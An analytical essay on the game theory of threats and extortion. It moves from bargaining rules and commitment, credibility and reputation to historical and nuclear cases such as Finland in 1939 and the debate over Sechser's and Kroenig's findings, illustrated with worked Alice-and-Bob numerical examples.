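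The choice of bargaining rule also affects how heavily people arm themselves. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two parties who claim the same piece of land. Each can use its labour to farm or to make guns, and more guns give it a better chance of winning all the disputed land in a fight. Extra land is worth less to a party that already has plenty, so both would rather divide the land than gamble on a fight.

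They compare three rules for dividing it. To see how the rules differ, suppose that Alice and Bob are dividing 100 acres and that each values land at the square root of its acreage, so 100 acres are worth 10. A fight would leave Alice with something worth 6 to her, the same as 36 acres, and Bob with nothing. The most Alice could hope for in a settlement is all 100 acres. The most Bob could hope for is 64 acres, worth 8, because Alice won't accept fewer than 36. The three rules then give these results, which are again new calculations:

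| Rule | What it makes equal | Alice's acres | Bob's acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | Each party's gain over what it would get from a fight | 88 | 12 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The fraction each party gets of its largest possible gain | 74 | 26 |
| Equal sacrifice | What each party gives up from the best it could hope for | 64 | 36 |

Without Alice's threat, all three rules would give Alice and Bob 50 acres each. Her threat has the least influence under equal sacrifice, where its only effect is to limit what Bob can hope for. The three rules differ only because each extra acre is worth less than the last. In the original example, where every dollar has the same value, all three give Alice $14,750, so Bob couldn't save any money by proposing an equal sacrifice.

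Anbarci and colleagues prove that if the two parties start with the same resources, they make the most guns under the split-the-surplus rule and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each gets half the disputed land under every rule, so the extra guns gain them nothing and take labour away from farming. Both are therefore best off under equal sacrifice. Anbarci and colleagues think this may help explain why diplomats condemn threats while their own countries stay armed. A norm against threats can save everyone money even if nobody disarms completely.

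A simpler model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose two equal parties dispute a prize worth 100, and each party's chance of winning a fight equals its share of total spending on weapons. They divide the prize by giving weight w to these chances and the remaining weight to an equal split. Each party does best to spend 25w. At full weight (w = 1), they spend 25 each, which uses up half the prize. At half weight, they spend 12.5 each. If one party instead has three times as many weapons as the other, it gets 75 at full weight and 62.5 at half weight.

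The stronger party will accept 62.5 only if it can't do better by fighting. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, the stronger party could expect three quarters of the remaining 80, which is 60, so it would accept 62.5 but reject an even split. A split that ignores weapons completely can fail even between equals, because if neither side arms, one could buy a single gun and take everything that survives the fight. The parties can safely ignore threats only if fighting would badly hurt the winner too.

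Losing trade can be one such cost. According to *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, if the parties have enough to gain from trading with each other, they can keep the peace without any weapons under either the equal-sacrifice rule or the split-the-surplus rule. Under Nash's bargaining rule, they always arm to some extent.

The proof that both sides prefer equal sacrifice offers limited comfort to a restrained group facing a party willing to threaten, because it applies to parties with the same resources. A party that gains from threats has little reason to agree to a rule that gives them less weight. Anbarci and colleagues found numerically that when the parties differ enough, there may be no rule that both prefer.

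### What the formula takes for granted

Nash's formula assumes that both parties know all the payoffs. Suppose instead that Alice's button erases a target's files, and she can't tell which targets value their files at $10,000 (one in three) and which value them at $2,000 (the rest). Every target would pay just under $2,000. Only a third would pay just under $10,000, and each refusal would cost Alice $500 because she has committed to pressing the button. The higher demand still earns her more, about $3,000 on average, so she chooses it and carries out her threat two times out of three. If she knew how much each target valued its files, she could set demands that every target would pay and would never have to carry out the threat.

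The formula also assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they can expect. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) presents a model in which tougher bargaining raises the risk that talks will break down, and the more risk-averse player gets a smaller share. Nash's original rule has the same implication. Suppose Bob values money at its square root, so that he would swap an even chance of $10,000 for a certain $2,500. If Alice is still risk-neutral, the product of their gains is largest when Bob keeps $3,500, so he pays $6,500 instead of the $4,750 he would pay if he were risk-neutral. A threat can therefore extract more from people who are afraid of losing everything, even if they have no more money than anyone else.

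Enforceable agreements matter because Alice keeps her button after Bob has paid. If she could make a fresh threat against whatever he had left, his money would fall from $5,250 to $2,875 and then to about $1,690. Further demands would stop being worthwhile only when he was down to $500, the cost of pressing the button. If Bob foresaw this, he would have much less reason to make the first payment.

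This result depends most on the assumption that Alice will certainly press the button if Bob refuses. If he thinks she would do so with probability p, the formula gives her $4,750 × p. The $1,000 she asks for in Baumann's example would then correspond to a probability of about 21%.

Some later work relaxes Nash's assumption that the parties are bound to their threats. *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* considers three versions of the model in which players choose whether to commit themselves. With two players, all three give essentially Nash's result, but with more players some don't. Using similar reasoning, Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, though this doesn't help Alice if she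 and Bob meet only once.

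## Why a target would believe the threat

Once Bob has refused to pay, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. If they meet only once, know each other's payoffs and can't make binding commitments, Bob has no reason to believe her threat, however much damage the button would do.

*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) starts from a result by Steven Shavell and Kathryn Spier. If carrying out a threat would leave the threatener worse off and she can only do it all at once, she can't extract anything, even if she can go on demanding money forever.

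People do pay extortionists, though, so something must make their threats believable. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, lectured on the problem in 1959. The printed version, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), lists four techniques. A threatener can bind herself irrevocably to carrying out the threat, put up something she will forfeit if she backs down, make the victim unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be, or seem irrational or actually be irrational, as Hitler was.

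### How much belief is enough

In December 1958, a woman passed a New York bank teller a note threatening to throw acid in his face. He saw a glass of colourless liquid and about ninety customers, and gave her $3,420. She dropped the bag on the pavement outside, and when somebody tried to give it back, she ran away.

The teller didn't need to be certain that she would throw the acid. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* explains Ellsberg's reasoning with made-up numbers. Suppose the harm to the teller is 0 if he refuses and nothing happens, 20 if he hands over the money, and 100 if he refuses and she attacks him. If the chance of an attack is p, the average harm from refusing is 100p, so he should pay if p is more than 20/100. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. For Bob, it is the $1,000 demand divided by the $10,000 loss, so he should pay if he thinks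 there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press the button.

Either of them can change Bob's critical risk. If Bob puts half his money where the button can't reach it, he stands to lose only $5,000, and his critical risk doubles to 0.2. Fear of ruin lowers his critical risk. If all his money is exposed and his utility is the square root of his wealth, he should pay once the chance of losing it is above about 5%.

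Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) applied the same idea to nuclear war. The critical risk in this case is the chance of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. Ellsberg argued that placing easily destroyed American missiles in Europe would lower this threshold, because the missiles would make an American first strike more damaging without doing much to deter a Soviet one. Missiles meant as a deterrent could therefore make Soviet leaders more willing to strike first.

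Alice has a threshold too. Suppose she has to press the button whenever a target refuses. If the chance of payment is q, on average she gains $1,000 × q and loses $500 × (1 − q), so the threat is profitable only if q is above 500/(500 + 1,000), or one third. In general, the chance of payment has to exceed the cost of carrying out the threat divided by the sum of that cost and the demand. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* similarly argues that extortion works well only if the threatener could gain a lot compared with what it could lose.

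| Alice's demand | Bob should pay if the chance of execution is above | Alice profits if the chance of payment is above |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 10% | 33% |
| $5,000 | 50% | 9% |
| $9,000 | 90% | 5% |

Alice can profit from a larger demand even if few targets give in, but a target will give in only if he is much surer that she means it. If Alice loses nothing by backing down when a bluff fails, she can ignore the last column. But then anyone can bluff, so Bob should take threats less seriously.

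### Burning the bridge

Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that having fewer options can make a threat more believable. He uses an old example of an army that keeps advancing because it expects its enemy to retreat across a bridge. If the enemy burns the bridge, the army has to decide what to do about an opponent that can't retreat.

Slantchev illustrates the advantage of commitment with a game in which two players in a crisis can each escalate or hold back. If only one escalates, that player gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both escalate, each loses 5. When neither can commit, the outcome he considers most realistic is that each escalates a fifth of the time and loses 0.2 on average. A player who first makes retreat impossible, and lets the other see it, gains 1, because the other then does best to hold back.

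A burned bridge, like a tripwire, suits a defender better than an extortionist, because the extortionist has to commit herself to moving. Schelling compares this commitment to setting fire to the grass behind you while the wind blows towards the enemy. The fire also has to go out if the enemy complies, or he has no reason to comply.

Alice could build a machine that presses the button at noon on Friday. If she can switch it off, Bob will expect her to switch it off at 11:59 whether or not he has paid. If nobody can switch it off, he has nothing to gain by paying. So she needs a machine that stops only if he pays, and she needs to prove that she has one. Software he can inspect might make this easier.

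Machines can also malfunction. Slantchev describes how the United States kept many of its nuclear bombers in the air during the tensest years of the Cold War. In a crisis they would fly towards their targets, and if they had needed an order to turn back, a failed radio could have started a war. The Air Force therefore had them wait outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they were ordered to attack. This was much safer, but it returned the decision to people who might hesitate.

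The side making the threat can also give the decision to someone less likely to relent. Schelling mentions serious proposals to put nuclear weapons at the disposal of German troops, on the grounds that they would be less reluctant than Americans to use them if the Soviet Union invaded. The other side may not believe the delegation is real. Slantchev points out that a leader used to absolute power might not accept that an American president can't overrule Congress. If the delegation is real and the other side ignores it, the result may be a disaster that nobody can stop.

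Ellsberg's second technique is to make backing down expensive. Alice might leave $600 with her friend Dan, who keeps it if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. Pressing costs her $500 and backing down costs $600, so she would rather press. But once Bob has refused, she and Dan would both be better off if she paid him $250 to release her from the bet. Bob should worry about the bet only if he thinks Dan is too stubborn to make that deal.

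Governments often back their commitments with their reputations instead of money. Schelling observes that if a country could cancel a commitment just by saying so, the commitment would have been worthless to begin with. When a country backs down, its other commitments become less credible.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling used the example of two climbers to explain what he called the "threat that leaves something to chance", according to History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*. The climbers are roped together, arguing furiously at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the rope would take them both down. But one of them could start stamping about near the edge, where she might slip. To make this threat, she only has to accept some risk of dying, rather than be willing to die.

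In Schwarz and Sonin's model of how much a threat can be worth, a victim pays an aggressor continuously. At any moment, the aggressor can take an action that both can see and that risks starting a war harmful to both. If the victim stops paying, the aggressor repeats this action until the payments resume. If the aggressor ever lets a missed payment pass, the victim concludes that the aggressor always will, and never pays again.

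Suppose each press of Alice's button has only a 10% chance of working, and she pays the $500 only if it does. A press then costs her $50 on average. Nine times out of ten nothing happens, and Bob still has everything to lose. If a failed press would make him start paying again, pressing is worthwhile when his future payments are worth more than about $56 to her. The original button would leave Bob ruined and unable to pay, so no future payment could justify pressing it.

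Bob might survive one refusal, but he has a 65% chance of losing everything if he holds out through ten presses. Schwarz and Sonin prove that if the aggressor's possible loss is small enough compared with the payments at stake, she can extract almost as much as the victim would lose in a war, though she would get nothing with an all-or-nothing threat.

A threatener can also make a threat credible by dividing the harm into small pieces. Schwarz and Sonin's example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London under Louis XV. When his superiors told him to resign and come home, he demanded money and permission to stay. He had secret letters about the king's preparations to invade Britain, but publishing them would have made him a hated traitor in both countries, so the French court didn't take him seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the correspondence and vague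 hints about the rest. The court let him stay and gave him an allowance.

Schwarz and Sonin think this also explains why nuclear weapons have been less useful for extracting concessions than people expected. A state with conventional bombers can destroy one bridge and then repeat its demand. Similarly, a manager who can only fire people has less power over them than one who can also impose small penalties.

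Their result depends on the aggressor never running out of chances to do harm. If Alice's button had ten charges, each destroying $1,000, she would have no reason to use the last one, because she would then have nothing left to threaten Bob with. Bob would therefore ignore a threat to use it, which removes her reason to use the ninth, and so on back to the first. D'Eon had a limited number of letters, so by this logic the king should have ignored him. Real victims may not reason that far ahead, or may not be sure the blackmailer does.

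The model also has many possible outcomes. In one, the victim never concedes anything and the aggressor never acts. In another, the aggressor risks war every five years to stay believable, and sooner or later war breaks out. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that the Irish Republican Army's campaign fits this kind of pattern, since its attacks usually killed few people but could have killed many more. But this is weak evidence for the model, because a model with so many outcomes would fit many other campaigns.

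### When other targets are watching

Alice has a better reason to press the button if Bob isn't her only target. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an extortionist with twenty targets. If one refuses, she carries out her threat, and the other nineteen learn that she means it. With Alice's numbers, she spends $500 to carry out that threat and collects $19,000 from the rest.

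Armstrong adds that the person making the threats might hope for one refusal. She would have $18,500 left after ruining one target, but only $18,000 if all twenty doubted her enough to haggle her down to $900 each. Punishing Bob pays for itself if, on average, it persuades at least one more of the others to pay.

This means that a target who never gives in may still not be safe. If Bob were Alice's only possible target and she knew he would never pay, she would gain nothing by ruining him. But with nineteen other targets watching, Armstrong points out, she may want to ruin him anyway so that they believe her threats.

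The argument reverses when one target faces many extortionists. A government that pays one group of hostage-takers encourages the next, so it has good reason to refuse even when refusing does great harm. The hostage-takers have no other governments to impress, so they have less reason to carry out their threats. When there are many extortionists and many targets, Armstrong thinks that several outcomes could be stable and that it is hard to predict which will occur.

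A reputation for ruthlessness is useful only against people who can't avoid you. People avoid doing business with someone known for wrecking deals, but a shopkeeper can't stop the mafia from walking in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible but also makes other people less willing to cooperate. A gang that also runs a legitimate business has more to lose from that reluctance than one that doesn't.

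The last of Alice's twenty targets can refuse safely, because no one is left for her to impress by punishing him. The nineteenth knows that punishing him therefore won't frighten the twentieth, so he can refuse safely too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to the first, so Alice's reputation seems to give none of them a reason to pay.

Economists usually get around this by assuming that the targets aren't sure what Alice is like. David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced this approach in 1982, and Dal Bó uses it to model a corrupt judge who gives unfairly harsh sentences to defendants who don't bribe her, so that later defendants will. Suppose Alice's targets think there is a small chance that she enjoys pressing buttons. The last target should pay if that chance is above 10%, the critical risk. With two targets left, 1% is enough, because even an Alice who doesn't enjoy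 it may press the button so that the last target stays unsure about her. With three left, 0.1% is enough. These thresholds are new calculations using Kreps and Wilson's method. If the line of targets is long enough, almost any chance that she enjoys it will make the early ones pay.

Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), in *Credible threats in extortion*, reach a related conclusion without relying on reputation. In their model, a gang decides in advance whether to invest in the means of violence, and its potential victims can't be sure whether it has. Extortion never occurs when there are few potential victims but always occurs, with some violence, when there are many, presumably because a gang can use the same weapons against every victim.

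Violence therefore need not mean that somebody miscalculated. Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) also find in *Extortion* that gangs sometimes destroy property even when everyone acts sensibly, and that better police protection can lead gangs to increase their activity.

### When the threatener wants to do the harm

So far Alice has cared only about her own money. Suppose she also values each dollar Bob loses at λ dollars. If he refuses, pressing the button gains her 10,000λ dollars and costs her $500, so she will press it if λ is above 500/10,000, or 0.05. This threshold is the weapon's cost divided by the damage it does, so its owner needs less spite if it does more damage per dollar.

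A party might value a rival's losses without any spite. Two companies competing for a single contract, or two states that each fear being conquered by the other, may care more about who is ahead than about how much they have. If Alice cares only about her lead over Bob, λ is 1. A payment of $1,000 from Bob puts her $2,000 ahead, while pressing the button puts her $9,500 ahead, so she would prefer a payment only if it were more than $4,750. Bob pays the same amount under Nash's formula, which also depends only on the difference between them.

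Slantchev argues that a threat can be believable even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. In Schelling's example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a truck and the driver stops, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more.

Spite is of limited use to an extortionist because it can lead her to carry out the threat even after the target pays. Suppose λ is 0.06 and Bob pays the $1,000. He has $9,000 left, and destroying it would be worth $540 to Alice, which is $40 more than it costs her, so she would still press the button. She would press it after a refusal but not after a payment only if λ is between 0.05 and about 0.056. Above that range, paying doesn't protect Bob unless Alice can bind herself not to press it.

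If λ is above 0.05, Alice also has a reason to press the button before demanding anything. Her demand then no longer fits the definition of extortion, and Bob couldn't protect himself by convincing her that he will never pay. A bad temper is more useful to an extortionist if only a refusal sets it off.

### Seeming not to care

In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks around London with nitroglycerin in his coat and one hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they think he would set it off. Schelling retells the story to show that it doesn't always help to seem rational. The chemist would die if he carried out his threat, but the threat still works as long as the police think he doesn't care.

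Bob's critical risk is only 10%, so Alice doesn't have to convince him that she is reckless. It's enough if he thinks there is a one in nine chance that she is, even if he is sure that a sensible Alice would back down. But a temper is easy to fake, and if many calm people act like Alice to get money, Bob should give less weight to her displays of temper.

States have tried this too. According to Schelling, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically. Schelling accepts that such outbursts can work, but he doubts that a government that has to look responsible in the rest of its foreign policy can keep them up. He also thinks no government can completely guarantee its own moderation, so even a calm one poses some risk. The size of that risk depends partly on who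 is in charge. McDermott argues that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk and their emotional self-control, and that theories of nuclear brinkmanship should account for these differences.

Alice might also be indifferent rather than enraged. If she is bankrupt and her creditors will bear the $500 cost, she neither gains nor loses by pressing the button. Bob can't rely on self-interest to stop her, and a trivial motive such as curiosity could be enough to make her press it.

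### Why paying has to make a difference

A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if compliance prevents the harm. The chemist's reputation keeps the police away, but it would be less useful for getting money from them, because they might not trust him to put the detonator down once they had paid. Schelling points out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling once tried to make his children behave by hinting at what might happen if he got angry, but this stopped working when one of them said that he was already angry.

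Bob therefore has to estimate how likely Alice is to press the button if he pays, as well as if he refuses. Suppose the chance is 25% if he pays and 30% if he refuses. If he refuses, he loses $3,000 on average. If he pays, he loses $1,000 for certain and has a 25% chance of losing the other $9,000, for an average loss of $3,250. He should refuse, even though the 30% risk is three times his critical risk.

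A deterrer can give this assurance easily, because each day that the target holds back and nothing happens confirms it. An extortionist needs the target's trust before the target pays. The ordinary Alice, who cares only about money, has no reason to spend $500 on pressing the button after Bob has paid, though she might come back with another demand. The methods that make a threat more believable can also weaken the assurance. A spiteful Alice may press the button anyway, a reckless one may forget what she promised, and a machine may fail to register the payment.

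Saddam Hussein's government made concessions over its weapons programmes in the 1990s, but it stopped making them when he concluded that nothing he did would get the sanctions lifted. Krebs on Security's *Please Don't Feed the Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters* (2026) describes an extortion gang that steals companies' data and harasses their executives and their families. The gang shows little interest in building a reputation for keeping its word. An expert at the security firm Unit 221B advises victims not to pay, because payment can't make the stolen data secret again and long negotiations encourage more harassment.

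A target can sometimes solve the problem by paying in instalments. Suppose λ is 0.06 again, so that Alice would press the button after a single payment of $1,000. If Bob instead pays her $100 a month for ten months, and will stop paying if she presses the button, she has a reason to wait for the next payment. After the tenth payment, she no longer has that reason. Schwarz and Sonin find that payments can prevent war with an aggressor who would profit from it, but only if they continue indefinitely. Some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual payments.

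## Threats between states and the fear of further demands

No court can make a powerful state keep a promise to demand nothing more after one concession. A government that gives up a province to avoid a war has to trust a neighbour that still has its army and now has the province too. This may be why weak states often refuse the demands of strong ones, even when they expect to lose the war.

### How often threats work

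In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Todd Sechser (2011) collected 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. He counted a threat as successful only if the target complied with the main substance of the demand. By that test, 87 of the threats (41.4%) succeeded.

Sechser counts a threat as a failure if the target complies only partly or if the challenger wins by force. When the United States demanded in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait, Iraq refused and a coalition army drove it out, so the threat failed even though the war that followed succeeded. Sechser records the use of force separately, so some of the 87 targets may have given in only after some fighting.

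The figure is not a success rate for extortion alone, because it includes demands that the threatener could defend as self-protection, such as the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. About 59% of the episodes involved territory, which both sides often claim, and only 15 episodes involved demands for reparations.

Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded less often (36.2%, or 59 of 163 episodes) than the rest (59.6%, or 28 of 47). Challengers that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded half the time, compared with one time in eight for those that didn't. Sechser warns that these simple comparisons can't replace an analysis that accounts for other differences. For example, a weak state may threaten a strong one only when it has unusually good reasons to expect success.

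### Why weak targets resist

Strong states may fail more often because they demand more. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models a threatener that doesn't know how much its target fears a war. Suppose they are arguing over land worth 100. If they fought, the threatener would have a 60% chance of winning all of it and would suffer damage worth 10. A tough target would suffer damage worth 5, and a weak target 20.

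A tough target can expect 40 − 5 = 35 from fighting, so it will give up at most 65. A weak target can expect only 20, so it will give up as much as 80. The threatener can safely demand 65, or demand 80 and risk a war. The larger demand is worth the risk if the chance of facing a tough target is below 50%. If the threatener grows stronger and war would cost it only 4, it will take the risk as long as that chance is below 62.5%. It then gains more on average but also gets into more wars.

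A weak target has a further reason to refuse if it expects another dispute. Suppose a second piece of land may come up later, and that both sides therefore give it 60% of the weight of the first. A weak target that hands over 80 now reveals its weakness and will face another demand for 80. If it fights, the threatener will take it for a tough target and ask for only 65 next time. Giving up 15 less later is worth 9 to the target now, so it will refuse any first demand above 71. The threatener could still get 80 if it could prove it would never come back, so it loses 9 in the first dispute because it can't make that promise.

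The model explains only part of the record. If the threatener is equally likely to start with any estimate of the target's toughness, its first threat has a 12.5% chance of failing in this example, rising to 19.5% when war is less damaging. The formula can't produce a failure rate above 50%, however damaging war is, but the stronger challengers in Sechser's dataset failed 64% of the time. Some of the gap may come from partial concessions, which the dataset counts as failures.

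Misjudgement could also account for some of it. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a challenger can win over a target that worries about its reputation by demanding less or offering something in return. But the challenger has to know how much the target thinks a concession would damage its reputation, and Sechser argues that military strength makes this harder to judge.

*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, however, casts doubt on theories that explain a threat's success by reputation or by assurances about the future. It draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to list every verbal threat by a US president, and every military mobilisation meant to compel another state, since 1970. But the results cover only the United States, which few targets would expect to annex them.

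### Finland and its neighbours in 1939

In the autumn of 1939, Joseph Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack through Finland. Sechser recounts that Stalin demanded a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian Isthmus, the use of Finnish ports and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns would give up a particular island. The Finns saw that the Soviets were trying to find out how much Finland would concede, and refused to cooperate.

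Stalin reduced some of his demands but wouldn't accept the Finnish counteroffers. The Red Army invaded on 30 November. After more than three months Finland asked for peace and gave up more land than Stalin had originally demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania faced similar pressure that autumn. Unlike Finland, they quickly accepted the Soviet demands, which included military bases on their soil, as the historian Geoffrey Roberts describes in *Dare to Appease*. The following summer the Soviet Union, with troops already there, demanded new governments and annexed all three countries. Finland lost land and many lives but stayed independent.

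This comparison supports the Finnish decision less than it seems to. Stalin asked Finland for border territory as well as bases, and he dropped his demand for a mutual defence pact when the Finns objected. Roberts blames the war on a failure of diplomacy, and Sechser thinks both sides were too confident in their bargaining positions. The war was worth fighting if Stalin would have used the bases to take the whole country, but if he would have been satisfied with a smaller deal, Finland fought unnecessarily and lost more than it had to. The Finns couldn't know which was true, and Stalin had no way to convince them that he would stop.

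### Whether nuclear weapons help

The success of a threat does not depend mainly on the size of the threatened harm. In Sechser's dataset, states with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of their 33 threats against states without them (18.2%), compared with 81 of the other 177 threats (45.8%). He thinks that only one of the six, a Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956, plausibly invoked the possible use of nuclear weapons.

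Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, argue that nuclear weapons are good for defence but bad for coercion. A state that wants a city gains little by destroying it. Using the weapons could also bring sanctions, isolation and new alliances against the attacker, which a state might accept to survive but not to win a border dispute. They point out that, despite having nuclear weapons, Britain failed to persuade Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal and China failed to get Vietnam out of Cambodia in 1979. A nuclear state could try to make its threats more believable through brinkmanship, but they find that leaders usually prefer to stay in control.

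Matthew Kroenig reached a very different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", each covering one state's outcome against another in a crisis between nuclear powers, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that such a state would suffer less in a nuclear war and is therefore willing to run a greater risk of one. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that states with superior arsenals are over ten times more likely than those with inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

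The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kroenig compares nuclear powers with each other and counts a state as winning if it gets what it wants from the crisis, whether or not it made a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether explicit threats work, including those against states without nuclear weapons. They object to Kroenig's data source, the International Crisis Behavior dataset, because about 85% of its observations contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union complained. The dataset lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had demanded anything from the other.

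Kroenig's sample is also smaller than it looks. According to South Asian Voices, an online policy magazine, the 52 entries come from only 20 crises. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, add that each pair of states appears twice, once from each side. If the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the result counts as two separate pieces of evidence, a win for the superior state and a loss for the inferior one. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, the nuclear strategy scholar Charles Glaser argues that Kroenig doesn't overcome the older argument that extra warheads matter little once each side can devastate the other.

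Both groups of researchers can study only the disputes that left a record. Suppose a nuclear power hints to 100 weaker states that it wants something. Eighty quietly agree, and the other 20 receive a public threat, after which five give in. The threat worked on 85 states, but a dataset of public threats would show a success rate of 25%. Sechser excludes implicit demands because a target may fail to understand them. He thinks leaving them out matters less for compellence than for deterrence, since it is hard to hint at a specific demand.

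*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* applies the same reasoning to nuclear crises. A state with a far smaller arsenal will usually give in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The weak states that enter a crisis are therefore the ones with the most to lose by yielding. This would explain the article's finding that superiority goes with victory when the two arsenals are similar but gives no advantage when they are very unequal.

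*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* finds that having the larger arsenal doesn't make a nuclear-armed opponent any less likely to start a crisis. That is some evidence against this account, because a state frightened enough of its rival's arsenal to give in silently would presumably also avoid provoking it.

Downes and Glaser argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024) that both camps have neglected this selection problem. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time, mostly under the conditions their theory predicts. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the theory behind nuclear superiority incoherent and the historical evidence for it selective.

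### How small payments add up

A target can lose a great deal through demands that each seem too small to fight over. Suppose Alice and Bob start with $10,000 each, and Alice demands 5% of what Bob has left, ten times in a row. His first payment is $500 and his last is $315. He ends up with $5,987, so his share of the total falls from 50% to about 30%.

Demands may also grow as Alice gets richer. If she asks each time for 5% of what she has instead of 5% of what Bob has, he has about $3,700 left after ten rounds, or 19% of their combined wealth. After 14 rounds he has only about $200.

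Bob might fight instead of paying. Suppose the winner takes everything, each person's chance of winning equals their share of the money, and the fight destroys a fifth of the total. If Bob fights at the start, he ends up with $8,000 on average. He would do better to pay $500 once than to fight, and even paying 5% of his money four times would leave him with $8,145. But a fifth payment would leave him with $7,738, so if he expects five or more demands, he does better to fight immediately.

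If Bob ignores the future, he never wants to fight, because he loses 5% of what he has left each time he gives in, while he would lose 20% on average by fighting. By the time he notices the pattern, he is also less likely to win.

Alice would rather collect four payments and stop than fight at the start, since the payments bring her to $11,855 and she too can expect only $8,000 from a fight. But she cannot make a binding promise to stop, and after the fourth payment she is stronger and has every reason to ask for a fifth. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that this inability to make binding promises causes preventive wars, which a state starts because it fears its opponent will be stronger later. The problem is worst when the parties bargain over something that is itself a source of power. A hill that overlooks the target's capital may have little value as farmland, but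 whoever holds it can make larger demands next time.

Instalments can restrain an aggressor here too. Suppose it would gain $2,000 by attacking. A single payment of $3,000 gives it no reason to hold back afterwards. Suppose the victim instead pays $150 a month for as long as the peace lasts. If the aggressor discounts the future by 5% a month, these payments are also worth $3,000 to it, but it would lose them by attacking. The victim will go on paying if it would lose more in a war than it pays and it believes that paying less would start one.

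Schwarz and Sonin prove that a stream of payments from the victim can keep the peace, even though each payment makes the aggressor stronger, if both sides care only about average outcomes. The arrangement can break down if they are risk-averse, because the victim is then especially afraid of losing everything and each payment makes that more likely. There may be no stream of payments large enough to satisfy the aggressor and small enough for the victim to risk.

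They apply this to the European powers that faced Hitler in the 1930s and had to decide each year whether to fight or make another concession. The powers let Germany postpone its war debts and rebuild its air force, and in 1938 they agreed that it could occupy part of Czechoslovakia. In their account, Britain eventually fought because it feared that Germany would become even stronger.

The same fear may explain why rulers refuse to share power just before a revolution. Nicholas II of Russia and Louis XVI of France may have expected any concession to help their opponents demand more. Both lost their thrones and their lives, so refusing can be dangerous even when conceding is too.

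### When paying one challenger makes sense

Bob's position is different if he faces several challengers and can't afford to fight them all. Suppose he has $2,000 for legal fees and each lawsuit costs $1,500. Carol claims a strip of his garden worth $500, and then Erin claims his house. If he fights Carol to show that he doesn't give in easily, he keeps the strip but has only $500 left, which is too little to defend the house. If he gives Carol the strip, he can afford to fight Erin.

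Treisman (2004) argues that appeasement can be rational, because a state with limited resources may need to give way in one place to deter challengers elsewhere. Critics usually object that appeasement encourages other challengers, but a reputation for toughness is of little use to a state that has used up its resources earning it. In Treisman's models, when fighting takes a lot of resources, or when the stakes are either high or low, the only stable outcomes involve some appeasement. His example of successful appeasement is Imperial Britain, which had more possible opponents than it could fight at once.

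Treisman's argument works best when the concession doesn't help the challenger make another demand. Carol can't do much to Bob with a strip of garden. But if she wanted the strip to block the road to his house, giving it to her would strengthen her in their next dispute. The argument also gives Bob no reason to keep conceding if Carol is his only challenger and returns every month.

### Threats to stop trading

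States can also threaten to stop selling something or lending money. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger define power as the ability to make a foreign government or company do something it would not otherwise do. In their models, a powerful country, or hegemon, threatens to cut off trade or finance, and its targets meet its demands to preserve the relationship.

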